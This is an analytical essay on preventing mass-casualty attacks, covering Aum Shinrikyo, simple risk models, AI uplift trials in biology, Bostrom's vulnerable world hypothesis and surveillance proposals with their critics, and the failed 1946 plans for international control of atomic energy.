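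Bleek counts Aum and the anthrax letters as the only two known private efforts of their type. Two events in the 42 years from 1975 to 2016 suggest a rate of one every 21 years, but an estimate from so few events is very uncertain. If attempts arrive at random, a standard 95% interval runs from about one every 6 years to one every 170 years.

Even that range relies on a record that may be incomplete. The authorities didn't notice Aum's biological attacks when they happened, so if the sect had given up in 1993, the world might never have learned of them. People who want to kill many others also choose from the weapons they think they can use. Their choices while biological weapons were very difficult to make are therefore weak evidence of what they would choose if making them were easy.

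The size of the event is a further problem, because someone willing to carry out an attack like the one on the Tokyo subway might not be willing to devastate civilisation. Bostrom defines such devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, which today would be about 1.2 billion people. That is more than 80 million times the death toll in the subway attack.

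### What small probabilities add up to

Suppose that *N* people are able to carry out an attack, and that each has a probability *p* of trying in any given year, independently of the others. The chance that nobody tries is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one attempt is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

An authority that stops a share *q* of attempts lets through an average of *Np*(1 − *q*) a year. When that number is small, it is roughly the yearly chance of a successful attack. The table uses a *p* of one in a million, purely for illustration.

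| People able to attack | Average attempts per year | Chance of at least one attempt in a year | Share to stop for a yearly risk of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 90% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 99% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 99.9% |
| 10 million | 10 | over 99.9% | 99.99% |

A yearly risk of 0.1% is a lenient target for an attack that could end civilisation, because it adds up to nearly 10% over a century. Most societies put up with a higher risk of an attack on the scale of Tokyo's. Bostrom makes the related point that the more destructive a single incident would be, the harder it can be to cause and still put the world in serious danger.

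The table also shows why access matters. Each tenfold increase in the number of capable people cuts the share of attempts that the authority can miss to a tenth. No police force comes close to stopping 99.9% of any serious crime, but a government may well be able to keep the number of capable people down by restricting a scarce material or a piece of equipment. Such a restriction would not require watching what people do at home.

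At present, attackers' own incompetence prevents many attacks from succeeding. If nine attempts in ten would fail without any interference, an authority facing one attempt a year would need to stop 99% of them rather than 99.9%. With competent biologists, a group like Aum would be much more likely to succeed, so the authority would need to stop a larger share of attempts.

The third possibility is to reduce *p*. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects to treating the apocalyptic residual as a fixed list of people, arguing that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalise some of its members and that more surveillance and policing could radicalise others. If tighter control cut the share of missed attempts to a tenth of its previous level but made attempts ten times as common, the number of missed attempts would stay the same. His main illustration is a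 physicist in a Chinese science fiction novel who turns against humanity after the Cultural Revolution. So the argument identifies a possible harm of heavy policing but doesn't show how large it would be.

### If attackers are not independent

The formula assumes that everyone has the same *p* and acts independently. Differences between people hardly change the result, which depends almost entirely on the average *p*. It matters much more if people are likely to attack at the same time, because of a war, a new ideology or someone else's successful attack.

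In an extreme case, a million capable people never attack in 99 years out of 100, and in the hundredth year each has a one in 10,000 chance of trying. The average value of *p* is still one in a million, but the chance of at least one attempt in a randomly chosen year falls from 63% to 1%. A society like this could go for generations without an attempt and conclude that it was safe.

It would need almost the same interception rate, though. There would be about 100 attempts in the bad year, and an authority that stopped 99.9% of them would still have a nearly 10% chance of missing at least one. Averaged over a century, that is slightly under 0.1% a year, about the same as before. In practice, the authority would probably do worse, since a police force that can handle one plot a year may not be able to handle a hundred.

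Failures to intercept attacks can also be related. Japanese officials made several related mistakes about Aum: they let its samples go untested, divided the case between regional forces and employed six of its followers. An authority could stop 99.9% of plots on average and still be helpless against the one group that had infiltrated it. Centralising control removes gaps between jurisdictions, which were a large part of the trouble in Japan, but it also lets one infiltrator or one wrong assumption affect every case.

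Dependence between attempts sometimes helps the defenders. If Aum's ten biological attempts had been independent, each with a 10% chance of working, the chance of at least one success would have been 65%. But the same inexperienced people made similar mistakes each time, so repeated attempts added much less to the chance of success than independent ones would have.

### Harm from people who mean well

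The discussion so far assumes that an attacker wants to cause harm. In a 2016 paper, Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a similar danger, the unilateralist's curse, that does not depend on bad intentions. It arises when each of several people can take an action alone and has to judge whether it would do more good than harm.

Suppose 20 laboratories independently discover something that would be dangerous to publish, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that publication is worthwhile. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The formula is the same as for attackers, but the probability for each person can be tens of thousands of times higher, because a reasonable scientist is far more likely to make a mistake than to want to kill millions. Even a few people are therefore enough to create a serious risk. Punishment does little to deter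 someone who is sure they are doing the right thing.

In Bostrom's story about easily made nuclear weapons, the US government bans a field of physics without giving its reasons. Someone who opposes the ban then works out the secret and publishes it, perhaps to show that the ban is pointless.

The 20 laboratories could remedy this without a ruler by agreeing to publish only when a majority was in favour. At least 11 would then have to make the same mistake, and if their errors are independent, the chance of that is less than one in a million. Giving every laboratory a veto would also prevent the mistake, but a single overcautious laboratory could then block a discovery that everybody needed. The harder problem is that people can't vote on a secret without being told it. In the same story, the physicist Leo Szilard has to choose between explaining the danger to his colleagues, which spreads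 the idea, and asking them to keep quiet without giving a convincing reason.

### Whether AI supplies the missing skill

An AI system that could teach laboratory work might remove some of the obstacles that stopped Aum. The sect had to choose between secrecy and expertise, because every specialist it approached might have gone to the police. A chatbot could provide some of that expertise without the sect recruiting anyone, although a company that monitored its users might notice. AI would help less with leaders who lied to Asahara or the member who decided not to take part.

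The most direct evidence is a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026). In the trial, 153 novices attempted a set of tasks in a real laboratory, some with AI help and some with only the internet. Both groups started with very little experience, averaging 4.3 and 4.6 on a 30-point scale. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the whole set, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

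Those percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other. The trial is too small to rule out a substantial effect, though it does rule out an enormous one. A standard calculation from those counts gives a range of effects, from AI cutting the completion rate to about a fifth of what it would be without AI to AI nearly tripling it.

The results are quite different for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on written questions and coding problems in biology. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and on some tests novices with AI matched or beat experts. The paper calls this 4.16 times more accurate, but that is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose a little over threefold. AI gave no clear benefit on one test, which asked for long written answers about virology.

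The two results are consistent with what Danzig's team believed about tacit knowledge. AI seems to help a good deal with what people can learn from text, and the laboratory trial gives no sign that it helps much with what they have to learn by hand. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and developers have released much more capable ones since. It also tested ordinary volunteers rather than a wealthy group that worked for five years, and such a group might benefit more from the same help.

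Even modest help to attackers would matter if it reached enough people. If AI tripled the number who could carry out an attack, and nothing else changed, an authority that had been stopping 99.9% of attempts would need to stop about 99.97% to keep the risk the same. A recipe for ruin could instead multiply the number of capable people by thousands, and the authority would have to cut its failure rate by the same factor.

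## Bostrom's plan for universal surveillance and global governance

Ordinary police work could probably have stopped Aum Shinrikyo, but someone acting alone would be much harder to find. In his 2019 paper on vulnerable worlds, Bostrom concluded that if mass destruction became easy, states would have to be able to watch everyone closely to stop such people, and some global institution would have to be able to make every state do so.

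Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed blessings). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck. He leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it doesn't.

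### If nuclear bombs had been easy to make

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". The remark annoyed him, and on a walk afterwards he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

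Secrecy would eventually fail, because other physicists would have the same idea. The government would then have to try to control the materials. It couldn't get rid of metal, and even if it banned glass and seized batteries, broken panes would lie everywhere and people would hide batteries before the police arrived. Meanwhile, extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities. The survivors would live without glass or electricity, under constant police raids, and might face execution on the spot for owning the wrong object. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

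The story shows that nobody in 1933 could have counted on physics making nuclear weapons hard to build, and that no institution of the time could have coped if they had been easy to build. It isn't evidence that such a discovery is likely.

Bombs that were only moderately easy to make would be less of a threat. If five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year, Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could instead make a pathogen that would kill billions after a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

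### The semi-anarchic default condition

The vulnerable world hypothesis applies only as long as the world remains in what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition, which has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that are illegal and that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
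- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

The world is "semi-anarchic" rather than fully anarchic because governments control a great deal. But even well-run states don't prevent every murder. This is tolerable while a murderer can kill only a few people, but it wouldn't be if one murderer could kill millions.

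Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it kills 15% of the world's population or cuts world output by more than half for over a decade. By his estimate, 15% is more than double the share of humanity killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic combined. He set the threshold short of extinction, at a level he considered bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures.

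### Danger from access and danger from incentives

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability, which call for different remedies.

| Type | What goes wrong | His example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A technology has a hidden risk, and people who mean no harm set off a disaster | A physics experiment converts the planet into "strange matter" | More caution before anyone first uses it |
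| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people can devastate civilisation | Easy nuclear bombs | Preventive policing |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to do something enormously destructive | A nuclear first strike that would safely disarm the enemy | Global governance |
| 2b | A great many actors have incentives to do slight damage, which adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Global governance |

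Type 1 is the danger from proliferation. Nearly everyone who has the weapon would choose not to use it, so the danger comes from the few who would. Watching for them is mainly a job for police within each country.

Type 2 resembles the competition that led Bostrom to propose a singleton. His first-strike example is a Cold War in which each side could track the other's missile submarines and neither could detect a launch in time. Whoever struck first would survive more or less unharmed, so two governments that both wanted peace might still rush to attack. Better domestic policing would not help, because the governments would be the attackers. It could even make matters worse. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars between states have depended on strong governments that could tax, conscript and spread propaganda effectively.

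The same disaster can be either Type 0 or Type 2a, depending on whether rivalry led people to take the risk. In 1942 Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but calculations indicated that it would not. Suppose the calculations had instead given a 1% chance of ignition, and settling the question would have taken another ten years. The scientists might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. Bostrom would count a resulting disaster as Type 2a, because rivalry would have pushed them into a risk they would otherwise have avoided. It would be Type 0 only if they would have gone ahead even without rivals.

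### Why one reluctant country could matter

Some Type 1 dangers require both remedies. Bostrom considers a pathogen that would kill billions if one malicious person released it. Every country's safety would then depend on policing in every other country, and a country that refused to watch its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects their privacy, would put everyone else at risk. He compares such a country to a failed state that gives pirates and terrorists a safe haven.

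Suppose such a country has 1% of the world's population, or about 80 million people, and one person in a million would use the weapon. That makes 80 attackers. If each of them could destroy a city of a million people, up to 80 million could die, which is well below the 1.2 billion deaths that Bostrom counts as devastation. But if a single release could kill billions, any one of the 80 could cause devastation, even with perfect policing in the rest of the world.

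So a threat from individuals can create a need for authority over states. That authority could leave the surveillance of individuals to national police, but it would have to be able to compel governments. According to Bostrom, it must prevent wars between great powers, suppress arms races in weapons of mass destruction, regulate the most dangerous technologies and deal with the very worst cases in which many small harms add up. It need not make states cooperate on many other issues. As far as the hypothesis is concerned, the authority could even be a single superpower, if it were dominant enough to impose emergency measures on the rest of the world.

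### The remedies Bostrom finds insufficient

Stopping all technological development would be nearly impossible, and Bostrom thinks it would itself be a catastrophe, because humanity would never get the benefits of later inventions. But he supports slowing particular lines of work. For example, he would discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power isn't worth making a bomb easier to build. He also wants protective technologies to arrive before the dangerous ones. This can delay the problem but doesn't solve it if defence remains much harder than attack.

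Bostrom doubts that changing people's motives would do much about Type 1. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to attack would reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation with a new weapon. It might take one, ten, a hundred or a thousand, and he treats each factor of ten as about equally likely. Halving the number of willing people helps only if the number required lies between the old total and the new one. That range covers about 0.3 of a factor of ten, since the base-10 logarithm of 2 is about 0.3. If the uncertainty spans three factors of ten, the reduction is about 10%, and if it spans six, it is about 5%.

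That estimate assumes many willing attackers. If most years pass without an attempt, halving the number of willing attackers roughly halves the yearly risk. Changing motives is also more promising when only a few specialists can use a technology at first, because their employers can screen them.

For Type 2b, Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person some share of their income but devastates civilisation if half of humanity does it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1% might be enough to tempt half of us. If people became twice as altruistic, so that tempting half of them took 2%, this would help only if the saving were between 1% and 2%.

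Secrecy works only temporarily at best, because others can rediscover what one scientist hides. Trying to suppress results can also draw attention to them. The argument over whether to publish certain bird flu research drew more attention to it than quiet publication would have. Deterrence doesn't stop people who don't mind being caught. Restricting materials works well when a weapon requires something scarce, but not when it requires only common items such as glass and a battery.

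The weaker measures can still help, and Bostrom suggests starting with them, for instance by tightening checks on laboratory staff and on buyers of biological supplies. He claims that none of them would work against every black ball. This limitation supports universal surveillance only if one insists on protection against the worst cases.

### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates what very intensive preventive policing might look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and software interprets the wearer's hand movements and surroundings. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a "freedom officer", who can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors.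 The software blurs intimate body parts, and other software and officials monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names as a reminder of how a government could use the system.

Bostrom calculated that if the system cost $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world output. For 8 billion people, that comes to $1.12 trillion a year, or about 0.9% of current world output, which is very roughly $120 trillion at market exchange rates. He added that the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes.

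The $140 is an assumption about future prices, however, and the cost would depend heavily on how often the software raises a false alarm. Suppose it passed just one minute of footage per person per day to human reviewers. Watching it all would take 27 million full-time officers, each working 1,800 hours a year. At $20,000 a year each, their pay would come to about $540 billion, nearly half the budget.

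### How many innocent people the system would accuse

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. One in a million would be 8,000 people worldwide. If a test identified all of them but also wrongly flagged 0.1% of everybody else, it would flag about 8 million innocent people. A flagged person would then have only about a 0.1% chance of belonging to the residual.

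Bostrom suggests that after easily made nuclear bombs had destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably accept a policy that imprisoned a hundred innocent people for every plotter. To meet that standard, the test could wrongly flag only one innocent person in 10,000, which would still imprison 800,000 innocent people. The result also depends on how many plotters there are, which nobody knows.

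| Number of plotters | Innocents accused per plotter if the test wrongly flags 0.1% | Error rate needed for 100 innocents per plotter |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 100 | 0.1% |
| 8,000 | 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 800 | 10,000 | 0.001% |

Continuous monitoring makes this harder. If the 0.1% were a daily error rate and each day's mistakes were independent, the system would wrongly flag about 31% of people at least once a year.

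A second check would help a lot. If it cleared 99% of the innocent people flagged by the first test, only 80,000 would remain, or ten per plotter. But if it also cleared 10% of the real plotters, 800 would go free. That might still be a great improvement for weapons that destroy a city, but it would be a failure for a weapon that could end civilisation in a single use. Rules that protect the innocent therefore let some attackers through, and each missed attacker can do more harm when the weapon is more destructive.

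The harm done by a false alarm also depends on what follows, which could be anything from a short call from an officer to a prison sentence. Bostrom mentions gentler possibilities, such as barring people under weak suspicion from dangerous equipment or making only people on a watch list wear the tags. Tags for a watch list of 8 million people would cost about $1.1 billion a year, a thousandth of the cost of tagging everyone. But a watch list offers no protection against attackers who have never aroused suspicion, whom the Panopticon is meant to stop.

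### The risk of permanent tyranny

The surveillance equipment would also help a government find its critics. Bostrom acknowledges that universal surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. Even without abuse, people who knew they were always being recorded might become more cautious and conventional.

Global governance would add a single point of failure. If a pernicious ideology or a special interest captured the world government, political progress might end permanently, because no outside power could correct it. Bostrom also suggests that a global institution might keep nuclear weapons in case anyone else tried to build them. Whoever captured that institution could then control the weapons too.

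One possible compromise is to build the system but leave it mostly off until a black ball appears. Bostrom takes this seriously because there might be very little warning. A laboratory could publish a result one week and a blogger could explain the next week how to kill millions with it, whereas a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build. Countries have had decades to remove the threat of nuclear war and have made only limited progress. But a dormant system would still tempt anyone who gained control of it. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and quotes the writer Julian Sanchez's warning that such an architecture would be difficult to dismantle.

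Bostrom replies that building the system could still reduce the risk of tyranny. If governments would otherwise build one in a panic after the first attack, a careful project begun in calmer times might be safer. This argument depends on the prediction that governments would build one anyway.

### When the cure costs more than the disease

Bostrom says that the hypothesis provides a reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, and that the weight of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He leaves open whether the other considerations outweigh this reason.

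A simple model shows what the answer depends on. Let *r* be the yearly chance of devastation without the system and *e* the share of that risk the system removes. Let *t* be the yearly chance that the system leads to a lasting tyranny which would not otherwise have happened. If *D* is the loss from devastation, *T* the loss from tyranny and *c* the yearly cost of living under surveillance, the system is worth having only if

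*e* × *r* × *D* > *t* × *T* + *c*.

For illustration, suppose devastation kills 15% of people, who lose 40 years of life each, an average loss of 6 years per person. Suppose also that tyranny makes 40 years of everyone's life half as good, which is equivalent to losing 20 years each, and that the system removes 90% of the risk of devastation. The table sets *c* to zero for now.

| Yearly risk of devastation without the system | Average life saved per person per year | Yearly risk of tyranny that cancels the benefit |
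|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5 hours | 0.0027% |
| 0.1% | 2 days | 0.027% |
| 1% | 20 days | 0.27% |
| 10% | 197 days | 2.7% |

On these numbers, Bostrom's plan does more harm than good once the chance of tyranny exceeds about a quarter of the chance of devastation. If the risk of devastation is 0.1% a year, that threshold is 0.027% a year, or less than 3% over a century. If the tyranny lasted five times as long and civilisation recovered from devastation within a generation, the threshold would be a fifth of that.

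Even without a tyranny, the everyday burden of the system could outweigh its benefit. If wearing the tag made life 1% worse, each person would lose the equivalent of almost four days a year, twice what the system saves them when the risk of devastation is 0.1%. A large fall in ordinary crime might reverse this by making *c* negative.

If the disaster killed everyone, the tolerable chance of tyranny would rise from 0.027% to 0.18% a year, which is higher than the 0.1% risk of extinction. Counting future generations need not change the ratio between these two risks, because a permanent tyranny would harm them too. But it would make the everyday burden of surveillance matter less if surveillance were needed only for a while. So the case for the Panopticon is much stronger against a weapon that could kill everyone than against one that could kill a sixth of humanity, and it is very weak while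 the yearly risk of either is tiny.

### Is there evidence that the danger is growing?

Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous. He had yet to see a data series showing that individuals can do more and more damage with guns, germs, planes or computer hacking, as people often say. He quotes Anders Sandberg, who compared weapons by a standard index of lethality and found no strong trend in the damage small actors could do. The deadliest weapons had become enormously more lethal over time, but nuclear weapons and the AK-47 rifle were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons required large support teams.

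This is good evidence against the claim that the danger has been rising steadily. It is weaker evidence against the hypothesis, because a black ball could be a sudden discovery with no trend leading up to it. Nielsen illustrates this with an imaginary planet that has a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand, each grain protected by a thin inert coating. Fire would be almost unknown there. The inhabitants would have no data suggesting that an intense spark and a little oxygen could set the sand alight, and they would discover the danger only when they understood enough chemistry to cause it. Nielsen hasn't done the detailed calculations, so the example is unproven.

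Hanson also warns that extreme cases make bad policy, as lawyers say they make bad law. It is very hard to weigh an unlikely disaster that more governance would prevent against one that it would cause. Bostrom looks for new dangers that governance could prevent and says almost nothing about those it could cause, because, he says, people already know them well. Hanson thinks this is a mistake, since futuristic surveillance could have drawbacks that nobody has noticed yet. His complaint seems fair, because looking for dangers on only one side will tend to make that side seem more worrying.

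### Who would act for humanity

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, object to the political language behind such plans. Governments have long used threats to national security to justify exceptional measures. If "humanity" replaces the nation, somebody has to decide what humanity is and what endangers it. They worry that a global security elite would do this from within the existing hierarchy of states and present its own interests as everyone's. They also distinguish a threat, which is direct and imminent, from a risk, which may be distant and uncertain. There are always more risks to guard against, so emergency powers based on them might never end.

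Ćirković thinks they have misunderstood Bostrom, whose measures become more intrusive only in proportion to the danger. Bostrom's argument does include that limit, but officials would have to judge how great the danger is, perhaps on secret evidence, because explaining a black ball in public could teach people how to use it. Bostrom's willingness to accept rule by a single superpower also makes the worry about hierarchy harder to dismiss.

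Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, adds a danger that has nothing to do with plotters. He argues that civilisation could collapse because it has accumulated many individually safe technologies that depend on one another. Modern farms rely on satellites, computer chips and remote servers, for example, and a farm that has abandoned its paper records may be unable to work without them. If a system requires all of its parts, and part *i* fails with an independent probability *F*ᵢ, the chance that the whole fails is

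1 − (1 − *F*₁)(1 − *F*₂)…(1 − *F*ₙ).

Watching individuals would do little about this kind of collapse, and a global surveillance system would itself be complicated. If it had 20 essential parts and each was down 0.1% of the time, the whole system would be down about 2% of the time, or about a week a year. It would then miss roughly 2% of attempts even if it never made a mistake while running. With a million people able to attack and one attempt a year, the system would have to miss no more than 0.1% of attempts. Engineers can add backups, and Manheim points out that computer networks are robust because people designed them to be. But backups protect mainly against failures the designers expected.

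### Faster research, or better maps of it

Someone may invent a defence that closes a vulnerability, which suggests speeding research up rather than policing it. Suppose a dangerous technology arrives 20 years before the defence against it, with a 5% chance of disaster in each year between. The total chance of disaster is 64%. If research went twice as fast, the gap would be 10 years and the chance would fall to 40%.

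The calculation assumes that an antidote exists and that faster research would bring it forward as much as the danger. It also keeps the yearly chance of disaster the same, although faster research might spread the dangerous technique to more people. Laws, inspections and public agreement also take time, so if the danger came sooner, governments would have fewer years to prepare. Still, a world authority that slowed all research for safety could easily delay the antidote, which would leave people dependent on the authority for longer.

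Ćirković would rather identify the black balls before anyone draws them. He proposes a map of possible technologies, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, showing what each invention makes possible and which branches are dangerous. Governments could then steer research away from those branches instead of waiting for a weapon to appear and trying to police everyone who might use it. He compares this to taking a car to a mechanic, who knows roughly how the parts fit together and doesn't need to monitor each one all the time.

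The comparison is optimistic, because mechanics work on cars that already exist. Ćirković accepts that the map would be extremely complex, but argues that experts have wrongly declared many technical tasks impossible. Attackers might also use a good map to decide where to look. Bostrom notes that risk assessment can increase risk by producing dangerous information, so the map's owners might have to keep its most important parts secret.

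### Surveillance that protects liberty

Nielsen takes Bostrom's argument seriously but thinks people should be extremely hesitant to accept the Panopticon, and he suspects there are alternatives. He asks whether a surveillance system could detect catastrophic plans while leaving people at least as free as they are now, and he calls such a system "provably beneficial surveillance". By "provable" he means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible and strong practical safeguards elsewhere.

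He was surprised by how little harm some existing surveillance seems to have done. Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens, yet serious abuse appears to be rare. He thinks it is worth finding out why Apple and the US National Security Agency have done less harm than the Stasi, though he doesn't offer either as a model. Part of the reason may be that Apple can't imprison anyone and its customers can leave, protections that people under a universal system would lack.

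Bostrom mentions a similar idea, "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must consent before the system operates and each official sees only the information they need. If each of three parties had an independent 10% chance of falling under a would-be tyrant's control, the chance of all three doing so would be 0.1%. But a single crisis could frighten or corrupt all three at once, which would make the chance much higher.

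Requiring consent would also make the system less effective. If each of the three parties wrongly refused 1% of justified requests, together they would block about 3%, which is far too many if one missed attack could end civilisation. Nielsen has not proposed a design that resolves this conflict. He mentions the messaging app Signal as an example of what can happen when the people in charge put users first. But Signal protects its users by collecting as little information about them as possible, while a system to catch a lone attacker would have to collect a great deal about everyone.

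## Nuclear weapons: from international ownership to inspection

Bostrom described his world authority as something for the future, but the United States formally proposed a limited one in 1946. It would have controlled the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. Its designers wanted one institution both to end the arms race between the great powers and to stop other countries from getting the bomb. The plan failed within a year. Over the next quarter century, governments built a weaker system based on inspections.

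### Why inspection looked hopeless

In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was its main technical adviser. The other three were executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. The group expected only to list options, but after seven weeks it agreed on a single plan, set out in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946).

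The obvious scheme was a treaty in which every country promised not to make bombs and let inspectors check. This would be hard to verify because peaceful and weapons programmes are the same for most of the way. Both need uranium, and a reactor that burns it produces plutonium whatever its owner intends. An inspector at a legal plant would have to work out what the owner meant to do with the product.

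Barnard and colleagues cited an estimate that one plant for enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to check people as well as instruments, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. They would be foreigners with legal immunity who could see industrial secrets, and Barnard and colleagues thought Americans would resent them as much as anyone would. Capable people wouldn't want such dreary work. An agency that only policed others would also fall behind technically, and it couldn't search for kinds of factories it didn't know about.

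The consultants gave the most weight to rivalry between countries. A country that suspects its neighbour of cheating has a reason to cheat too. If governments could legally run plants a few steps away from producing a bomb, every such plant would give other governments grounds for suspicion. The treaty would leave this motive to cheat in place, and inspectors would have to contend with it.

### What ownership would change

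The consultants proposed taking the dangerous activities away from governments. An Atomic Development Authority would own the ore and run the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium. It would be illegal for anyone else to open a uranium mine. The mine itself would be a "red light", so inspectors would not have to prove what the ore was for.

This depended on the need for uranium, the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium is useful only to someone who already has a fair amount of uranium. The consultants accepted that control would be much harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron, which is close to the case Bostrom later imagined. They also believed that rich uranium ores occurred in only a few places.

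The Authority would do its own research, including research on explosives, so that it knew at least as much as anyone trying to cheat. The consultants hoped this would also attract good scientists. Countries would keep the safer work, such as medical research and power stations running on "denatured" fuel, which was meant to be unusable in a bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) notes that such fuel is not technically possible, although people believed at the time that it was. The plan therefore misclassified some dangerous work as safe.

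The plan also prepared for the Authority's collapse by spreading its plants among several countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, others would have plants of their own. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants conceded that any system of safeguards involves some risk, but they thought this should be compared with the risk of having no international control.

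Joining required the United States to give up its monopoly. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might shorten another country's five-year effort to build a bomb by up to a year. The consultants answered that the monopoly would end anyway and the plan would only make it end sooner.

### Punishment and the veto

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American position at the United Nations. Baruch's speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the Authority but gave private industry a larger part in mining and refining. He also wanted the treaty to fix severe penalties in advance for offences such as seizing one of the Authority's plants. Permanent members of the Security Council would not be able to use their veto to protect an offender.

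He argued for this because there might be little time to respond. He thought a country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, but one that seized a working plant might need only 12 months, or much less if it had prepared in secret. A long debate in the Security Council could use up the whole warning period.

Zaidi and Dafoe consider the veto strategically irrelevant. If a great power broke the treaty, the only real sanction would be war, and other countries could go to war whatever the Council's rules were. Acheson and the journalist Walter Lippmann made this point at the time. But Baruch had stressed the veto's importance to the American public so often that he had little room to compromise.

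The Authority would have owned the dangerous plants and relied on states to defend them. Nobody proposed giving it an army that could defeat the United States or the Soviet Union, so even the most ambitious official plan of 1946 stopped well short of a singleton. The plan's threat of punishment was only as credible as the strongest members' willingness to fight each other.

### Who would disarm first

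Under the American plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. Baruch also wanted an early survey of the world's uranium, including Soviet uranium. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, complained that the Soviet Union's only bargaining strength was that Americans did not know what ore it had or how far its technical work had progressed. The plan asked the Soviet Union to reveal both, after which the Americans could decide whether to continue.

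Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order on 19 June. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, countries would outlaw atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six. Each state would punish its own offenders, and the veto would remain. The United States would have had to destroy its bombs before there was a system for checking that other countries weren't making them.

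In February 1947 Gromyko told the Security Council that the American proposals were one-sided and aimed at a monopoly. According to the UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records* (1947), he argued that a detailed control system would inevitably take time, and that waiting for it had already caused an eight-month delay. Countries had managed to ban poison gas in war, he said, so they should be able to ban a weapon even more dangerous to civilians.

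The comparison with gas is weaker than it looks. Summerscales (2026) points out in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that the Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical weapons but not their ownership. Countries could keep gas to retaliate with, so a secret stock gave only a limited advantage. But if every other country had destroyed its atomic bombs, a few hidden ones might have been decisive.

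It is doubtful that either side still wanted an agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe write that by mid-1946 the American government had lost whatever hope it once had and went on negotiating for propaganda. According to the UMD Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or desirable. In December the UN commission voted for the American plan by ten to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice killed it.

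### Whether better diplomacy could have saved the plan

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure had more than one sufficient cause. The most general one they give is a conflict between transparency and security. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have revealed exactly where to bomb, and might also have weakened the Soviet regime at home. Less thorough inspections would have left the Americans open to a surprise. There may have been no level of inspection that both sides could accept.

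The two governments also saw little reason to compromise. American planners wanted the bomb to make up for their smaller army in Europe, and many of them expected to stay ahead for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union lacked both the industry and the high-grade uranium needed to build a bomb, but it tested one in August 1949. Stalin had been fully committed to building one since August 1945.

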